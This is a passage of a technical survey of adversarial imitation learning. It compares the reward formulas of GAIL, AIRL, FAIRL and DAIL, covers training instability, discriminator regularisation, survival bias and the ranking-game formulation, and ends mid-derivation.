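AIRL's reward is the sum of GAIL's formula and $\log D$. GAIL's formula is steep where the expert goes more often than the learner and nearly flat where it goes much less often, so it mainly attracts the learner to neglected actions. The reward $\log D$ has the opposite shape, so it mainly discourages overused actions. The learner overuses both B and C, but C more. The rewards for B and C differ by 0.22 under GAIL's formula, 0.47 under $\log D$ and 0.69 under AIRL's. The two labels for GAIL's reward explain why Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL as only discouraging overuse, while Chirra and colleagues describe it as only encouraging neglected behaviour.

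*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared the same four formulas in a large experiment. AIRL's formula worked best when the demonstrations came from trained policies, and GAIL's worked best when they came from people. The choice remains open in two papers from 2026. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* uses $\log D$ to reward a language model's answers, while *PDM* uses the logit to reward legged robots.

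### Why FAIRL punishes the expert's favourite action

Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL to minimise the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)$. Surprisingly, FAIRL's reward is negative only for action A, even though the expert plays A more often than the learner does.

The derivation correctly shows that the learner's average FAIRL reward, with the best discriminator, is minus the forward KL divergence. But the policy step holds the reward fixed, so it does not account for how the reward changes with the policy. That change has no net effect on the average for AIRL, but it does for FAIRL, where the step in the table moves the learner away from the expert and raises the forward KL divergence from 0.20 to 0.37. Repeating the step with the best discriminator drives the probability of A towards zero.

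The rule $-g'(w)$ gives a different reward for the same divergence, the plain ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected this reward because its average under the learner is always 1, which they took to mean that the policy would receive no signal. That inference seems wrong, because the ratio still differs between A (1.75), B (0.67) and C (0.33), and one step with this reward lowers the divergence from 0.20 to 0.09.

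FAIRL nevertheless did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments. With four demonstrations, it scored 7,924 on HalfCheetah, 6,607 on Ant, 4,297 on Walker and 3,379 on Hopper, compared with 8,043, 6,024, 3,979 and 3,393 for AIRL. Behavioural cloning never exceeded 1,804. A likely reason is that FAIRL's reward peaks at a logit of −1, where the learner visits a state-action pair about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and falls with further overuse. Early in training, the learner spends most of its time in states the expert seldom visits, and there the reward correctly favours pairs that the learner overuses less. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the process differently, as covering the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards.

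They also found FAIRL harder to tune. Its best reward scales were far larger than AIRL's, and on Ant, AIRL did well over a wider range of settings. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, FAIRL did much worse than the other three reward formulas, and clipping its reward helped significantly. The paper gives the exponential term, which can become very large, as the suspected cause.

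### When the learner cannot match the expert

All these divergences are zero when the learner matches the expert, so the choice among them matters most when the learner cannot. Ke and colleagues consider a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy that can only vary its steering around one central value cannot match this behavior.

Suppose the expert goes left, straight and right with probabilities (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), where straight means a crash. One available policy nearly always goes left, and another picks each direction a third of the time:

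| Learner's left, straight, right | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 1.59 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The safe driver scores better only under the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises doing what the expert almost never does, while the forward KL divergence heavily penalises leaving out something the expert does often. Under GAIL's divergence, as under the forward KL, the better-scoring policy crashes on a third of its runs. Ke and colleagues observed this pattern in their tests, where learners trained with the reverse KL divergence chose one of the expert's options and those trained with the other divergences steered between them.

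The direction of the KL divergence seems to matter less when the policy can come close to the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to test whether AIRL beats cloning because of its choice of divergence. FAIRL beat cloning too, so they concluded that the advantage comes from matching the states the expert visits, which cloning does not do. FAIRL's policy step is faulty, so it tests the forward KL divergence imperfectly, but the conclusion about states does not depend on the direction.

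### How close AIRL is to the supremum loss

Sikchi and colleagues list AIRL and GAIL among the methods that use the supremum loss. The resemblance is clearest in the gradient that trains $f$. For the supremum loss and for AIRL respectively, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\nabla f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\nabla f]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[(1-D)\nabla f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[D\,\nabla f].$$

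If $D$ is one half everywhere, the gradient of AIRL's discriminator objective is half that of the supremum loss, so the discriminator starts by widening the return gap. After that, an example counts for less the more confidently the discriminator labels it correctly. In the three-action example, the upward pull on the reward for A becomes $0.7\times0.364$ and the downward pull becomes $0.4\times0.636$. Both are 0.255, so they cancel and training stops. Under the supremum loss, the pulls stay at 0.7 and 0.4, and only a cap stops the reward from growing.

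Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that AIRL's divergence, like GAIL's, is the largest return gap after subtracting a penalty. In terms of rewards, the penalty is

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\,r+e^{-r-1}\,\big],$$

and the best reward is the logit minus 1. In the example it has a gap of 0.428 and a penalty of 0.201, which leaves 0.227, the reverse KL divergence. AIRL is therefore an instance of the game with a penalty, but not of the plain supremum loss. Sikchi and colleagues say as much elsewhere in their paper, where they note that the link to divergences needs additional regularisation.

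AIRL also departs from the plain game by fixing the form of the discriminator. In the plain game, the same function measures the return gap and serves as the policy's reward. AIRL trains $f$ but gives the policy the reward $f-\log\pi$. At the optimum, this reward is zero everywhere, although $f$ still ranks the expert's actions.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) goes further and classifies AIRL as non-adversarial. Its argument is that the discriminator serves to estimate the log of the expert's occupancy over the learner's, and the policy can use this estimate to improve. If $\ell$ is the logit for the old policy, any new policy satisfies

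$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\rho_E)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{old}})-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\text{new}}}[\ell].$$

The learner gets closer to the expert if its gain in reward exceeds its distance from the old policy. Always playing A earns the highest logit, 0.560, but is 0.916 from the old policy, so the divergence from the expert rises from 0.227 to 0.357. If the learner instead maximises $f$ plus its own entropy, it reaches the expert's mix of actions in one step.

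### Searching for a better formula

AIRL's logit has no lower limit, and *PDM* notes that it can drop sharply. Engineers often bound the reward by hand. For example, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps a walking robot's imitation reward between 0 and 1 to stabilise learning. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) looked at non-logarithmic formulas for the reward.

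The language-model search that Chirra and colleagues ran in 2025 began with the four formulas in the table above, written as short programs. In each of ten generations, they drew 20 pairs of formulas and gave each pair, with its scores, to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new formula combining the two. They then trained policies with every new formula on the simplified Space Invaders game and kept the ten that ended closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. The whole search tried 200 formulas in three hours. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

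$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big],\qquad \sigma(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

It reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL's formula. In the three-action example, the rewards are 0.480, 0.123 and 0.025.

They then tested DAIL on seven tasks not used in the search: two other MinAtar games and five robot tasks in the Brax simulator. Each result is an average over 16 training runs from 10 demonstrations, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The table compares DAIL with the reward for another f-divergence, the squared Hellinger divergence, and with a Wasserstein version of GAIL, which replaces the classifier with the supremum loss over 1-Lipschitz rewards.

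| Task | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (MinAtar) | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Hopper | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

GAIL scored 0.52 on Asterix and 0.85 on Breakout. AIRL did poorly on the games, probably because mostly negative rewards encourage a player to end the episode early. On the robot tasks, DAIL had a higher mean than AIRL but a slightly lower median, and AIRL did better on Reacher. The Hopper scores show that return is an imperfect measure of imitation, since a faithful copy of the expert would score 1.

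The language model seems to have helped the search. A standard evolutionary method with the same budget of 200 trials found a formula that did worse than DAIL on six of the eight tasks, including Space Invaders. But on Asterix, that formula scored 1.27 to DAIL's 0.66.

Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's results to its bounded range and to how little it rewards bad behaviour. During training, most of the learner's logits lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching −2 that they associate with nearly random play. At a logit of −2, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.127, which is 18% of its reward at 0. DAIL's gives 0.002, less than 1% of its own reward at 0. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with DAIL became less random than those trained with GAIL, much like a policy trained on the task's real reward. Removing either factor from DAIL's formula worsened its performance on Space Invaders, which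 fits this explanation. The top five formulas from a separate search on Breakout included the same formula, apart from a factor of 2.

DAIL's reward increases with the logit everywhere, so by the rule $-g'(w)$ it corresponds to a divergence with $g'(w)=-1/\big((1+w)(1+w^2)\big)$. With the best discriminator, a small enough policy step under DAIL reduces that divergence, just as a step under GAIL's reward reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The paper states that DAIL's formula matches no valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. This is true if one derives rewards as FAIRL does, by setting the average reward equal to minus the divergence.

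## Why adversarial imitation is hard to train

With the best discriminator and a small enough policy step, adversarial imitation moves the learner towards the expert. Real training meets neither condition. The discriminator is a neural network trained for a few gradient steps on a finite sample, and the policy changes again before the network has adjusted to the last change. As a result, returns swing up and down during training, and a learner that has reached the expert's level can fall below it again.

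### A reward that moves with the policy

Alternating best responses can cycle forever, and gradient steps have a milder version of the same problem. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, write GAIL's training as a pair of differential equations, as if both players took a stream of tiny steps. The equations are simplest for one action in one state, without the entropy term. Suppose the expert plays the action with probability $E$. Let $\eta$ be the learner's probability minus $E$, and let $\delta$ be the discriminator's output minus one half. If one measures the reward relative to its value at $D=\tfrac12$, then near the solution

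$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx-8E\,\delta-2\eta,\qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt}\approx 2\delta.$$

A pendulum with friction obeys the same kind of equations. When the learner overuses the action, the discriminator's output falls below one half, the reward falls with it, and the learner plays the action less. By the time the learner is back at $E$, the output is still too low, so the learner overshoots. Only the term $-8E\delta$ damps the swings, and it is weak for rare actions. If the expert plays the action 10% of the time, each full swing is 28% as large as the one before. At 1%, it is 88% as large. (This sketch lets one probability move alone, although the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1.)

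Many later methods also learn action values by bootstrapping, which means using their own predictions of future reward as training targets. The rewards, the targets and the data then all change at once, as Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) point out in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

The size of the rewards changes too. GAIL's reward is 0.92 for a pair with $D=0.6$ and 6.9 for one with $D=0.999$, so a more confident discriminator can multiply the rewards without any change in behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy is to rescale returns by their running average size. Blondé and colleagues tried two such methods, but neither helped, and both made the results significantly worse on the Hopper and Walker robots. They attribute this to the running statistics, which still include rewards from earlier discriminators.

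Reusing old data causes a related problem. The original GAIL uses only fresh data from the current policy, which is one reason it needs millions of practice steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reduced that number about tenfold by training from a replay buffer, a store of the learner's past transitions. But the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of the learner's current and old policies. Suppose the learner in the three-action example has reached the expert's mix of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but half of the buffer still comes from its earlier mix of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The buffer's overall mix is (0.55, 0.25, 0.2), so the best discriminator still scores A as underused. One policy-gradient step of size 1 under GAIL's reward then raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.72, away from the expert.

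Weighting each stored pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability in the buffer would remove this error. Kostrikov and colleagues considered these weights hard to estimate and likely to make the updates noisy, and found that training worked well without them, possibly because comparing the expert with an average of past policies slows the cycling, as it did for best responses.

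### A discriminator that is too accurate

In the parking example, suppose the learner always stops 2 metres from the expert's spot. A flexible discriminator can separate learner from expert perfectly, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of $\log 2$. Like the L1 distance, it does not depend on how far apart they park. GAIL's reward is about 0.001 where $D=0.001$ and 0.0001 where $D=0.0001$, so the learner gets almost no indication of which way to move.

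This situation is common when states are continuous. A demonstration in the usual robot benchmarks supplies about 50 state-action pairs, and even a learner with exactly the expert's policy would almost never visit those same pairs. A large enough discriminator network could therefore always tell the learner's sample from the expert's. The reward is informative only because something, such as the network's limited size or a penalty, prevents this.

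An overfitted discriminator can also give the recorded pairs narrow peaks of high reward. Blondé and colleagues argue that bootstrapping carries these peaks into the action values and that the policy then overfits to them. They expect the damage to be worse in methods that bootstrap, because adding up the rewards of a complete run would dilute a single peak.

The discriminator may also separate the samples by features irrelevant to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how this gets worse as training succeeds. Early on, the expert's behaviour is easy to distinguish from the learner's. As the learner improves, that difference shrinks, and any other differences between the samples become more reliable clues than behaviour.

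In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. A version of GAIL that cut episodes short once the learner seemed to be succeeding scored about 165 out of a possible 200. Adding a blue and a green block that played no part in the task reduced the score to about 30. The discriminator had memorised the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks. It gave the training demonstrations outputs near 1, meaning expert, but classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's. Performance improved considerably when the learner's practice episodes started from the recorded arrangements, because the discriminator could no longer use them to tell the learner from the expert.

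*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the risk in terms of occupancy, as the possibility that the learner converges to a part of the state space where its behaviour is meaningless.

### Survival bias

Even an accurate discriminator can give the learner a reason to prolong an episode or end it early. Most software gives no reward after an episode ends. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so every extra step adds to the return. The alternative, $\log D$, is always negative, so each one reduces it.

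In a small example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The learner moves from state 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator gives it $D=\tfrac12$ and a reward of 0.693. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so $D=\tfrac23$ and the reward is 1.099. The move from 2 back to 1 has a reward of zero because the expert never takes it.

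With $\gamma=0.99$, the direct route has a return of $0.693+0.99\times1.099=1.78$. The detour has 2.44, because it collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. Going back and forth forever would collect 34.8 under the same rewards. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms, which changes the numbers but not the comparison.)

Always-negative rewards have the opposite fault: they can favour ending the episode early. Suppose a walking robot matches the expert perfectly and never falls, so that $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere. Each step then earns $\log D = -0.693$, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the return is −69.3. If the robot instead falls after 10 steps, and the discriminator gives those steps only a 1% probability of being the expert's, each earns −4.6 and the return is −44. Falling therefore earns the higher return. AIRL's logit can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator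 easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that learners then often end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

One correction is to learn a reward for the time steps after an episode ends. This method treats a finished episode as entering an absorbing state, which the learner can never leave, and adds one transition in that state to the record of each finished run. An extra input to the discriminator indicates whether the episode is over, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to reach the end. The learner then collects the resulting reward at every later time step.

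In the example, each record now has one more entry. The absorbing state makes up a third of the expert's entries and a fifth of the learner's, so its reward is 0.981. The other rewards change as well:

| GAIL's reward | Return of the direct route | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the end | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| Learned reward after the end | 97.7 | 96.4 |

The value of the absorbing state can be calculated directly, as its reward times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than letting the value network learn it. The correction has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* notes that it turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment. The software must also distinguish episodes that ended because the robot fell from those that ended because time ran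 out.

Survival bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper with a discriminator that always output one half, so every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the demonstrations. The policy reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning, because staying upright is most of the task. The same reward formula failed completely on a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations, while their corrected method learned the task.

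Fixed-length episodes can hide the fault. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the learner does, adding a constant to the reward changes all returns equally, and the learner cannot end an episode early. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes for their robot tasks but let the MinAtar games end naturally, because a fixed length made performance on the games much worse. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the robot tasks, so testing on those alone would not have revealed its poor results on the games.

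### Limiting the discriminator

Most remedies for overfitting restrict how sharply the discriminator can distinguish nearby points. A gradient penalty subtracts from the discriminator's objective a term of the form

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_{s,a}D(s,a)\rVert-k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty and $k$ is a target slope, often 1. The original version measures the slope at random points on the lines between expert pairs and learner pairs. Blondé and colleagues found that penalising only slopes above $k$ works about as well, so an upper limit seems to be enough.

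In the parking example, if the logit can change by at most 1 per metre, the best discriminator assigns a logit of 1 to the expert's spot and −1 to the learner's, 2 metres away. The logit rises steadily between the two spots, so every step towards the expert's spot increases the reward. This limit shrinks the reward class and brings GAIL closer to the game with 1-Lipschitz rewards, although the discriminator keeps its logistic loss.

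Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope through its weights. It divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. With common activation functions, the whole network then cannot stretch distances either. This limit applies everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty acts only around the points where the slope is measured. Spectral normalisation also needs less computation, since a gradient penalty roughly doubles the computation in the discriminator's backward pass.

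*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) adds an information bottleneck to the discriminator, which limits the mutual information between an observation and the discriminator's internal representation of it. This keeps the discriminator's accuracy down, so the learner still gets a useful signal. The method learned skills such as running from video alone and substantially outperformed earlier adversarial methods.

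How much these limits matter depends on the rest of the algorithm. Blondé and colleagues trained simulated robots from 10 demonstrations, using a replay buffer and bootstrapped values. Without a gradient penalty, the learner collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number around 1, helped considerably more, but the learner still fell far short of the expert. With a gradient penalty, it came close to the expert. They repeated the test with the original form of GAIL, which uses only fresh data, and the learner reached its best performance even without the penalty. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it did so sooner than with the penalty. This fits their view that bootstrapping makes the method sensitive to sharp changes in the reward.

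Limiting how sharply a discriminator's output can change does not stop it from using irrelevant features. In the block-lifting task, the discriminator has to recognise block positions to give a useful reward, and the limit applies equally to the red block and the other two. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, and GAIL still failed with the extra blocks.

In one remedy, the designer uses knowledge of the task to supply expert and learner observations that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first 10 frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames with at least 50% accuracy, training reverses its loss on them. This change raised the score with the extra blocks from about 30 to about 180. The method also needed random changes to the images' brightness, cropping and rotation, and scored about 10 without them.

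### Half a million trained agents

Most of these tests changed one or two parts of one implementation. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* instead trained over 500,000 agents on continuous-control tasks in a common framework, varying 57 design choices in a first sweep and 43 in a second. Because the settings were combined at random, the results can show whether a choice helps in general or only with one particular set of other choices.

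Handling absorbing states explicitly was crucial in tasks with variable-length episodes. Regularising the discriminator mattered mainly on the harder tasks. Of the seven regularisers in the study, spectral normalisation did best overall, but ordinary techniques from supervised learning often matched it. These included dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

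Regularisation helped more with demonstrations from people than with those from trained policies, and the reward formula that worked best also differed between the two. A method that looks robust on the usual benchmarks, where the expert is a trained policy, may therefore need new settings for human demonstrations.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Blondé and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that dropout and weight decay also limit a network's slopes, though less directly. On this reading, the large study supports smooth rewards in general but not the gradient penalty in particular.

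Results from 2025 make a general ranking of regularisers harder to defend. Chirra and colleagues compared five settings on the MinAtar games for GAIL and for their own formula, DAIL. The table shows average normalised scores:

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

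For GAIL, spectral normalisation was by far the worst regulariser, and none improved the average score. The settings came from the large study, which had chosen them for continuous control, so better tuning might narrow the differences. But DAIL scored 0.80 with the same spectral normalisation, which suggests that the best regulariser depends on the reward formula. The effects also varied between games. A gradient penalty raised GAIL's score on Space Invaders from 0.61 to 0.81 but lowered it on Asterix from 1.18 to 0.52.

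Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, replace the classifier altogether. Their method starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's outputs on expert data and to predict them badly on the learner's data. The prediction error $h$ is therefore low where the expert goes and high elsewhere. Training the second network maximises

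$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[h],$$

which is the return gap under the reward $-h$. Spectral normalisation keeps the slope of $h$ under control, so this is close to the Wasserstein version of the supremum loss.

The policy's reward, $e^{-h}$, is bounded between 0 and 1, but because it is positive, it still encourages the policy to prolong episodes, as GAIL's reward does.

The experiments used 1, 4 and 11 demonstrations of 50 pairs each, in 720 runs including the baselines. The method reached expert performance across the tasks and outperformed the other methods without a gradient penalty. A simulated humanoid learned to walk from as few as 20 transitions. A standard Wasserstein discriminator did worse, so the choice of distance alone cannot explain the result. Simple measures of prediction error worked on other tasks but failed on the humanoid, which needed a more elaborate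 one. Behavioural cloning also did very well on the humanoid when given all 11,000 recorded pairs from 11 demonstrations, so the method's advantage is clearest when demonstration data is scarce.

### Damping and what theory guarantees

C-GAIL (Luo et al.) damps the swings directly by subtracting $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$ from the discriminator's objective, where $k$ now sets the strength of the damping. In the paper's equations, this adds $-k\delta$ to the rate of change of $\delta$, like extra friction on the pendulum. For the action that the expert plays 1% of the time, $k=1$ reduces each swing to 17% of the one before, instead of 88%. The practical version averages the penalty over the pairs in the data, so a rare action gets less damping than this.

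With four demonstrations and a method based on Discriminator-Actor-Critic, C-GAIL's penalty made training about five times as fast on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. It reduced the range of the oscillations about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker. By the end of training, it had more than halved the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's on all five robots. When added to the original GAIL, the penalty raised the average return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411 and cut the spread between runs from 187 to 21. The gains in average return on the other robots were small, and behavioural cloning matched or beat C-GAIL on four of the five.

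Luo and colleagues also prove that GAIL with an entropy bonus cannot settle at the expert's policy. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's reward is the same everywhere, so only the entropy bonus still changes the policy, and it makes the actions more random. In the three-action example with an entropy weight of 0.1, training settles at about (0.64, 0.23, 0.13) instead of the expert's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Ho and Ermon's theorem likewise describes the solution as a compromise between matching the expert and maximizing entropy. This result cannot explain why runs without an entropy bonus are unstable.

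Luo and colleagues designed a second correction, for the policy, to remove the shift. They prove that training with both corrections converges if it starts close enough to the expert, but only for a simplified problem with a single step. The second correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm therefore leaves it out and has no convergence guarantee, even for one step. The practical algorithm also should not move the resting point closer to the expert, because holding $D$ near one half weakens the reward relative to the entropy bonus. The improvement in the experiments more likely comes from smaller swings.

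Other convergence results cover cases simpler than practical training. The no-regret guarantees for small environments with tabular policies cover only the average of the learner's policies. The proof for alternating updates applies only to linear environments with quadratic costs. In 2020, Yufeng Zhang and colleagues proved global convergence for very wide neural networks, whose outputs remain almost linear in their weights during training. According to Luo and colleagues, that proof also assumes independent samples and an environment with linear structure, and another result requires a strongly concave objective.

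Minshuo Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 that training more general versions of GAIL reaches a stationary point, where the gradients are zero. The policy at that point may differ from the expert's. None of these guarantees covers methods that combine networks of ordinary size, bootstrapped values and a replay buffer of correlated data from old policies, as most practical methods do.

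## Replacing the largest gap with a fixed target

Under the supremum loss, the reward player always gains by widening the gap, so a cap or penalty has to limit the gap. In the ranking game of Sikchi and colleagues, the reward player is given ranked pairs of behaviours and only has to find a reward function that gives the better behaviour in each pair the higher average reward. The policy player still maximises its return under that reward function. Microsoft Research, where one of the team worked, said the work was motivated by doubt about whether imitation needs to consider the worst case at all.

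A designer sets up a ranking game by choosing the rankings, the loss that turns them into a reward, and the order in which the players adapt to each other. The usual imitation game is a ranking game with the supremum loss, in which the only ranking puts the expert above the learner. T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry loss and ranks only recorded trajectories.

### Pulling rewards towards a number

Sikchi and colleagues' own loss, $L_k$, is a regression. It pulls the reward towards a chosen number $k$ on the expert's data and towards 0 on the learner's:

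$$L_k(R)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[R(s,a)^2\big].$$

At a single state-action pair, the loss is $\rho_E(R-k)^2+\rho_\pi R^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives

$$R^*=k\cdot\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi},$$

which is $k$ times GAIL's best discriminator. The two methods therefore learn the same function, one with squared error and the other with a logistic loss. GAIL then passes $-\log(1-D)$ to the policy, whereas here the policy receives $kD$, which always lies between 0 and $k$. Since this reward is never negative, it has the same survival bias as GAIL's, and Sikchi and colleagues add absorbing states to episodes that end early.

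In the three-action example with $k=1$, the reward is (0.636, 0.4, 0.25) and the gap per step is 0.101. The supremum loss gives 0.6 for rewards between −1 and 1, or 0.3 for rewards between 0 and 1, the range used for $L_k$ here. The gap reaches $k$ only if the expert and learner never visit the same pairs, although Sikchi and colleagues call $k$ the intended performance gap. Once the learner matches the expert, the reward is $k/2$ everywhere and the gap is zero.

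$L_k$ is closer to the supremum loss than it looks. Writing the reward as $R=r+k/2$ and expanding the squares gives

$$L_k=-k\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r^2]+\tfrac{k^2}{2}.$$

If the reward class allows shifts by a constant, minimising $L_k$ is the same as maximising the return gap minus a penalty on squared rewards. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *LS-IQ* for a different method, which uses targets of opposite sign instead of $k$ and 0. $L_k$ differs from GAIL's penalised gap mainly in that a regression can have more than two targets.

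### Rankings among imperfect behaviours

Suppose someone ranks a third behaviour, M, above the learner and below the expert. Adding up the gaps for the two neighbouring pairs gives

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_M}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_M}[f]\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f].$$

M's return cancels, so the supremum loss selects the same reward as it would if M were unranked. That reward may contradict the ranking. If M plays the three actions with probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the worst-case reward (1, −1, −1) gives M an average of −0.4, below the learner's −0.2.

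$L_k$ gives M its own target. For targets of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best reward is (0.607, 0.455, 0.3). Under this reward, the learner averages 0.469, M 0.485 and the expert 0.546. Compared with the two-target reward, M's lead over the learner grows from 0.006 to 0.016, but the expert's lead over the learner shrinks from 0.101 to 0.077. Sikchi and colleagues note that extra rankings can weaken their guarantee in this way, and they rely on easier policy training to make up for it.

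The regression does not guarantee the right order because it fits the reward of each pair separately instead of the average reward of each behaviour. In simulations with random behaviours, it got almost all comparisons right when there were many states, but it got fewer right as the number of rankings grew.

One of two sources of extra rankings is interpolation between trajectories. The method takes a learner trajectory and an expert trajectory of equal length, blends them step by step, and gives each blend a target between 0 and $k$. In the parking example, where the learner always stops 2 metres from the expert's spot, plain $L_k$ leaves the reward between the two spots undetermined. With interpolation, the halfway point also gets a target, so the reward rises towards the expert's spot. These rankings are correct if the true reward is linear in what the method observes, but they can otherwise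 be badly wrong. For example, if one flight path passes to the left of a tree and the other to the right, the path halfway between them can hit the tree and still be ranked above the learner's.

The other source is offline preferences, which are rankings of recorded behaviour that people supply or that come from data with known rewards. Even unlimited demonstrations show only what the expert does, not which of two failures is worse. Sikchi and colleagues argue on their project page that preferences can provide this information and are easier to collect than demonstrations, though learning from preferences alone may require many of them.

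### Who leads and who follows

In a Stackelberg game, the leader chooses its move knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can. The two players in the ranking game have different objectives that need not be exact opposites, so the choice of leader affects how they train.

If the policy leads, the reward network trains almost to convergence on data from recent policies, and the policy then takes a few steps. GAIL also trains its reward on current data, but usually updates the discriminator only a few times. If the reward leads, it must change slowly, so Sikchi and colleagues also train it on data from every earlier policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm similarly kept every policy it had found.

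They compared the two versions on Hopper by changing the problem after 100,000 steps. When new demonstrations showed the robot hopping backwards, the policy-led version adapted faster, because the reward-led one still had to fit rankings from the old task. When the robot instead became 20% heavier, the reward-led version recovered faster. They think this is because it had learned a reward that holds over more of the state space.

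### How much the guarantee promises

Small errors in training leave the learner at an approximate equilibrium. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be how far its return falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, and let $\epsilon_r$ measure the error from training the reward on a finite sample. If $R_{\max}$ caps the learned reward and $R^E_{\max}$ the expert's true one, Sikchi and colleagues' theorem bounds the imitation gap by

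$$\frac{4R^E_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi+4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_r}}{k}}.$$

If $\gamma=0.99$ and $k$ and both caps are 1, the imitation gap cannot exceed 100 even without the theorem. With a policy error of 0.1 and no reward error, the theorem's bound is 12.6. With the same policy error and $\epsilon_r=0.0001$, the bound rises to 81. The appendix proof has $4\sqrt2$ in front of $R_{\max}$ where the main text has 4, and using $4\sqrt2$ raises the bound to 96, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

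Some of this looseness comes from the proof. With $k=1$, the gap under the best $L_k$ reward equals

$$\frac12\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)^2}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi},$$

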